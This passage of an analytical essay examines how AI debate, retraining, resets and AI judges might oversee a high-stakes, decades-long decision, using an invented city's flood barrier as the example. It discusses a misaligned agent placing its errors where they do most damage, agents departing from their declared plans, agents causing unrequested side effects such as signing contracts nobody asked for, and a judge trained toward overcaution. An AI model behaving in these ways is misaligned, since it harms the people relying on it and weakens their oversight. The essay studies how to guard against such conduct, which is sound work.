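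Claim 3 relies on further training during use. The company holds a debate about everything the agent does and regularly retrains it on the verdicts. For claim 4, the company restricts what the agent can affect. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours and sends back a research paper, then the company resets the datacentre, erasing everything else. Another version of the model checks the paper in several debates, and the company uses it only if it passes all of them. Even so, Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

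### Why one large decision is different

Claims 3 and 4 depend on low stakes, meaning that no small number of decisions can do much damage. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) defines this with three quantities. The most that any single decision can cost is ρ, the number of decisions the system makes before training can catch up is k, and the total number of decisions is T. With a perfect training objective, the system's total shortfall compared with an aligned one should grow no faster than

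ρ × k × √T

The proof covers only simple kinds of model, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

Suppose an agent in the invented city controls the drainage pumps. Each decision can cost at most $1,000, and training catches up after ten decisions. Leaving out a constant factor, the limit is $1 million over 10,000 decisions, or $100 per decision, and $10 million over a million decisions, or $10 per decision. The barrier is one decision, so T is 1 and the limit is at least ρ, the whole amount the city could lose, which means the formula guarantees nothing.

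A low average error rate doesn't solve this problem. At a 1% error rate, if the city makes 1,000 decisions with $100,000 at stake in each, it should expect to lose about $1 million and will almost never lose more than $2 million. If it stakes the same $100 million on one decision, the average loss is still $1 million, but the city has a 1% chance of losing all of it, with no later decisions to make up for the loss.

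The chance could also be much higher than 1%, because an average doesn't show which questions the system gets wrong. An agent with ten errors in 1,000 answers could make one of them about the barrier. Buhl and colleagues assume that a misaligned agent makes its errors where they do the most harm. They therefore define Z as the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, and argue that the agent can't take that many before the next reset.

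A conjunctive plan fails if any one of its steps fails, so Z is 1. Suppose each of the barrier's ten steps depends on one decision by an agent, and each decision has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 9.6%. If the city instead relies on five measures, any three of which are enough, the plan fails only if at least three decisions are wrong. The chance of that is about one in 100,000, but it would be much higher if the same error could affect several measures.

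Splitting a project into small decisions doesn't make it safe either. Christiano points out that a situation can get worse through a thousand tiny changes, none of which people understand. The barrier will involve thousands of orders for steel and cement, each of which could be harmless on its own.

Learning from real results is too slow to help. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) studies a controller that makes an agent more cautious after bad results and less cautious after good ones. Overman and Bayati prove that this keeps the long-run rate of bad results at or below a chosen target. But if results arrive D decisions late, the limit on the average rate so far rises by D divided by the number of decisions made. If an agent makes 100 decisions a year and learns each result 38 years later, D is 3,800, and the extra term takes 380,000 decisions, or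 3,800 years, to fall to one percentage point. Overman and Bayati also say their method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. It also needs a default action that never causes a loss, and the city has none, because it can flood behind the dikes too.

Buhl and colleagues have some ideas for higher stakes, though they are far from confident in them. For instance, a company could hold debates about actions the agent is only considering, and have the agent consider many before it takes one. They also think people may make fewer mistakes about the most harmful actions, so that the remaining errors matter little. The second idea seems doubtful for the barrier, since a mistake about upkeep in year 25 could ruin the plan without looking alarming today.

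### Build, reject, test or go in stages

The council can make a reasonable choice without a guarantee, but it needs the judge to give a probability as well as name the winner. Suppose new cost estimates show that the barrier would leave the city $100 million better off than the dikes if it works and $120 million worse off if it doesn't. The barrier is then worth building only if its chance of working is above 120/220, or 54.5%.

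Suppose the judge gives a probability of 60%. Building now is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120, or $12 million on average, while rejecting the barrier and raising the dikes instead is worth zero by definition.

The council could also pay $10 million for a pilot, a small gate across a side channel of the harbour. Suppose the pilot's result is correct 80% of the time, both when the barrier would work and when it wouldn't.

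- The barrier would work and the pilot passes: 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%
- The barrier would fail but the pilot passes: 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%
- The pilot fails: 44%

If the pilot passes, the barrier's chance of working rises to 48/56, or 86%, and the council should build. If it fails, the chance drops to 27% and the council should raise the dikes. The average result is 0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 120 − 10, or $28.4 million. The pilot reduces the chance of losing $120 million from 40% to 8%, but it also creates a 12% chance that the council rejects a barrier that would have worked.

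The council could instead start building the barrier and commit in stages. Suppose the first section provides the same information as the pilot, and stopping after it would cost $30 million. The city would stop if the news were bad, and otherwise would have wasted nothing, because it needed that section anyway. This approach is worth 38.4 − 0.44 × 30, or $25.2 million.

| Choice | Average gain over raising the dikes |
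|---|---|
| Reject the barrier | $0 |
| Build it now | $12 million |
| Build the first section, then decide | $25.2 million |
| Run the pilot, then decide | $28.4 million |

Staging would beat the pilot if stopping after the first section cost less than about $22.7 million.

Debate can help with this choice even when it can't settle whether the barrier will work. The advisers can argue about how informative the pilot would be, which the judge may find easier to decide using load tests and the records of other pilots. A $10 million pilot is worth running here only if its result is correct more than about 65% of the time.

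### When waiting doesn't help

If the barrier's success depends mostly on later councils paying for upkeep, the council will learn almost nothing from a small pilot gate. A pilot that is right only half the time leaves the estimate at 60%. The council would then build anyway, and its average gain would fall from $12 million to $2 million because it had wasted $10 million on the pilot.

Delay can also cost too much. If the pilot takes two years and the city expects to lose more than $16.4 million by waiting, for example because of floods or rising construction prices, it should build now.

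The hardest problem to notice is a pilot that differs from the full plan. A side channel is calmer than the harbour mouth, so a small gate might pass there even if the large gates would jam. Suppose it passes 80% of the time when the barrier would work, as before, but also 60% of the time when the barrier would fail. A council that misses the difference will think a pass raises the barrier's chance of working to 86%, when the correct figure is 67%. Even a council that knew the correct figure would gain only $9.2 million on average from running the pilot, less than from building now. The opposing adviser has a reason to point out such differences before the city spends the money.

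### Signposts that reopen the debate

Once the council commits to a plan, it needs to know when to reconsider. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe a method that the research organisation RAND developed while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Planners list the assumptions that a plan depends on and work out which could fail within the planning period. They choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is becoming more or less likely to fail. They also plan "shaping actions", which help an assumption hold, and "hedging actions", which prepare for its failure.

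Dewar explains these terms in a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, using the example of dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost. Phoning ahead for a table is a shaping action, and asking to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedging action. In the invented city, the council could shape the outcome by paying upkeep money into a fund that later councils can't spend on anything else. It could also hedge by keeping the land behind the dikes free of buildings, so that the city could still raise the dikes.

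A debate is a good time to choose signposts, because each adviser has a reason to look for the assumptions its opponent depends on, and nobody knows the results yet. Suppose the advisers agree that the chance of more than 30 centimetres of silt collecting at the harbour mouth over the next two winters is 10% if the barrier would work and 50% if it wouldn't. If that much silt collects, the barrier's chance of working falls from 60% to 23%; otherwise it rises to 73%. A trainer could use the same measurement to score the advisers' forecasts, but as a signpost it is meant to make the council hold a new debate, which should compare only future costs and benefits.

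Dewar and colleagues say the main difficulty is choosing signs that are unambiguous and that nobody has produced to mislead. A signpost such as "signs of excessive silting" would start an argument about what is excessive, so it needs a number, a date and a named surveyor who doesn't work for the contractor. The barrier's advocate will prefer signposts that are unlikely ever to appear, and its opponent will prefer ones that appear constantly. If the council accepts ten signposts, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in any year, then each year it will have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

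A signpost can also come too late. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans assumed continued economic growth. In late 2000, Dewar's team pointed this out and the head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished. If a council cuts the upkeep budget in year 25, the barrier will already have stood for 17 years, and only the fund and the spare land will be of much use.

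### Whether the agent follows the plan

The council's verdict is about a particular plan, but an AI agent assigned to carry out that plan may do something else. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans for software repairs, website tasks, and household tasks in a text simulation. The models then acted one step at a time, with the plan available but not enforced. A program checked whether they completed the planned steps in order.

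The models mostly did not keep to the plan. Oota and colleagues report that models kept to it in 22% to 45% of runs on three of their four test sets, although their detailed results include one model that reached only 12% on software repairs. On the fourth set, which consisted of website tasks, the figure was 42% to 68%. The models kept to longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they kept to roughly 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

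These figures are rough, because the checking program agreed only weakly with two human checkers, scoring 0.31 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two people agreed with each other about as weakly, at 0.35. Departing from a plan isn't always wrong. An agent that finds soft clay where the survey reported stiff clay, for example, should stop and reconsider. But once the agent departs from the plan, the verdict no longer covers what it is doing, so the council should treat a major departure as a signpost.

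Software that made the agents follow the structure of their plans often improved results. One model's success rate rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. The 92% came from a method that carried out several plans and kept the one whose result looked best, but a city can't build several barriers and then choose among them.

Another of their results is more worrying for anyone who judges plans in advance. On the household tasks, a model rated each plan from 0 to 3 for how well it suited the task. The correlation between rating and success was never stronger than 0.18, so the ratings explained at most about 3% of the variation in success. A plan can therefore look good to a judge without being much more likely to succeed. This doesn't show that debate would do equally badly, since the rater heard no opposing argument and the plans were for short tasks.

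### Judging a long record

The council can also have someone check what the agent did, but the evidence may be a single wrong action among thousands. In *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), people recorded themselves doing office and design tasks on a computer, with a median of 121 steps. The instructions came in pairs that differed slightly. The researchers created failures by matching a recording with the other instruction in its pair, so the work looked complete but wasn't what the instruction asked for. In one case, the instruction asked for a triangle, but the person had drawn a pentagon, then coloured and exported the design correctly.

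Lù and colleagues tested eleven AI models as judges. The table shows results for the harder of their two test sets, which contained tasks that three other models had often misjudged.

| Judge | Accepts good records | Rejects bad records | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools to search the record | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, given the whole record | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
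| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.5 had the best average, but it rejected more than a quarter of the good records. If the city had one good record for each of the barrier's ten steps, and errors were independent, GPT-5.5 would accept all ten only 3.6% of the time. Qwen would accept all ten 53% of the time, but it would miss a bad record nearly four times as often as GPT-5.5.

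The judges had the most trouble spotting unrequested side effects, such as a project update posted to the wrong channel, where everybody in the organisation could read it. This is a serious weakness for a construction project, where an agent could finish the gates on time but also sign a contract nobody asked for.

The recordings show people making near-miss errors, not AI agents crashing or gradually drifting off course, so a judge might do better or worse on an agent's real work. The judges also had to find each error themselves. In a debate, an opponent could point to the screenshot with the pentagon, but Lù and colleagues didn't test this.

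### What the track record leaves out

If the council keeps using debate, it will want to know how often the verdicts were right. Suppose it debates 100 plans over the years, adopts 40 and sees 30 of those succeed. Its accuracy on the adopted plans is 75%, but it can't observe how the 60 rejected plans would have turned out. If half of them would have succeeded, only 60 of the 100 verdicts were right, compared with 84 if one in ten would have. The council can only conclude from its record that between 30% and 90% of its verdicts were right.

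Debate rules that reject sound but fragile plans would therefore look better in this record than they are. A trainer who uses the record to adjust the judge will also probably make it too cautious, because the judge will lose reward for approving plans that fail but never for rejecting plans that would have succeeded. Dewar and colleagues see a similar difficulty in testing a planning method, since following one plan over time can't prove that the method works unless a competing plan runs in parallel.

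The council can recover some of the missing information. It can score both advisers on forecasts that resolve whichever plan it chooses, such as surge heights and silt build-up. It may also learn from another city that builds something close to the rejected plan, although the two harbours will differ. For small, reversible choices, such as which pump to install, the council could adopt a few rejected proposals at random. If it tried six of the 60 and three succeeded, it would estimate that half of the rejected proposals were good, with a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

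For each plan, adopted or rejected, the council should write down the exact question, the judge's probability, the signposts and any later departures from the plan. It can then check whether adopted plans that a judge gave a 60% chance of success succeeded about 60% of the time. It should also record which version of the model argued each side, because a good record for one version is weak evidence about its replacement.
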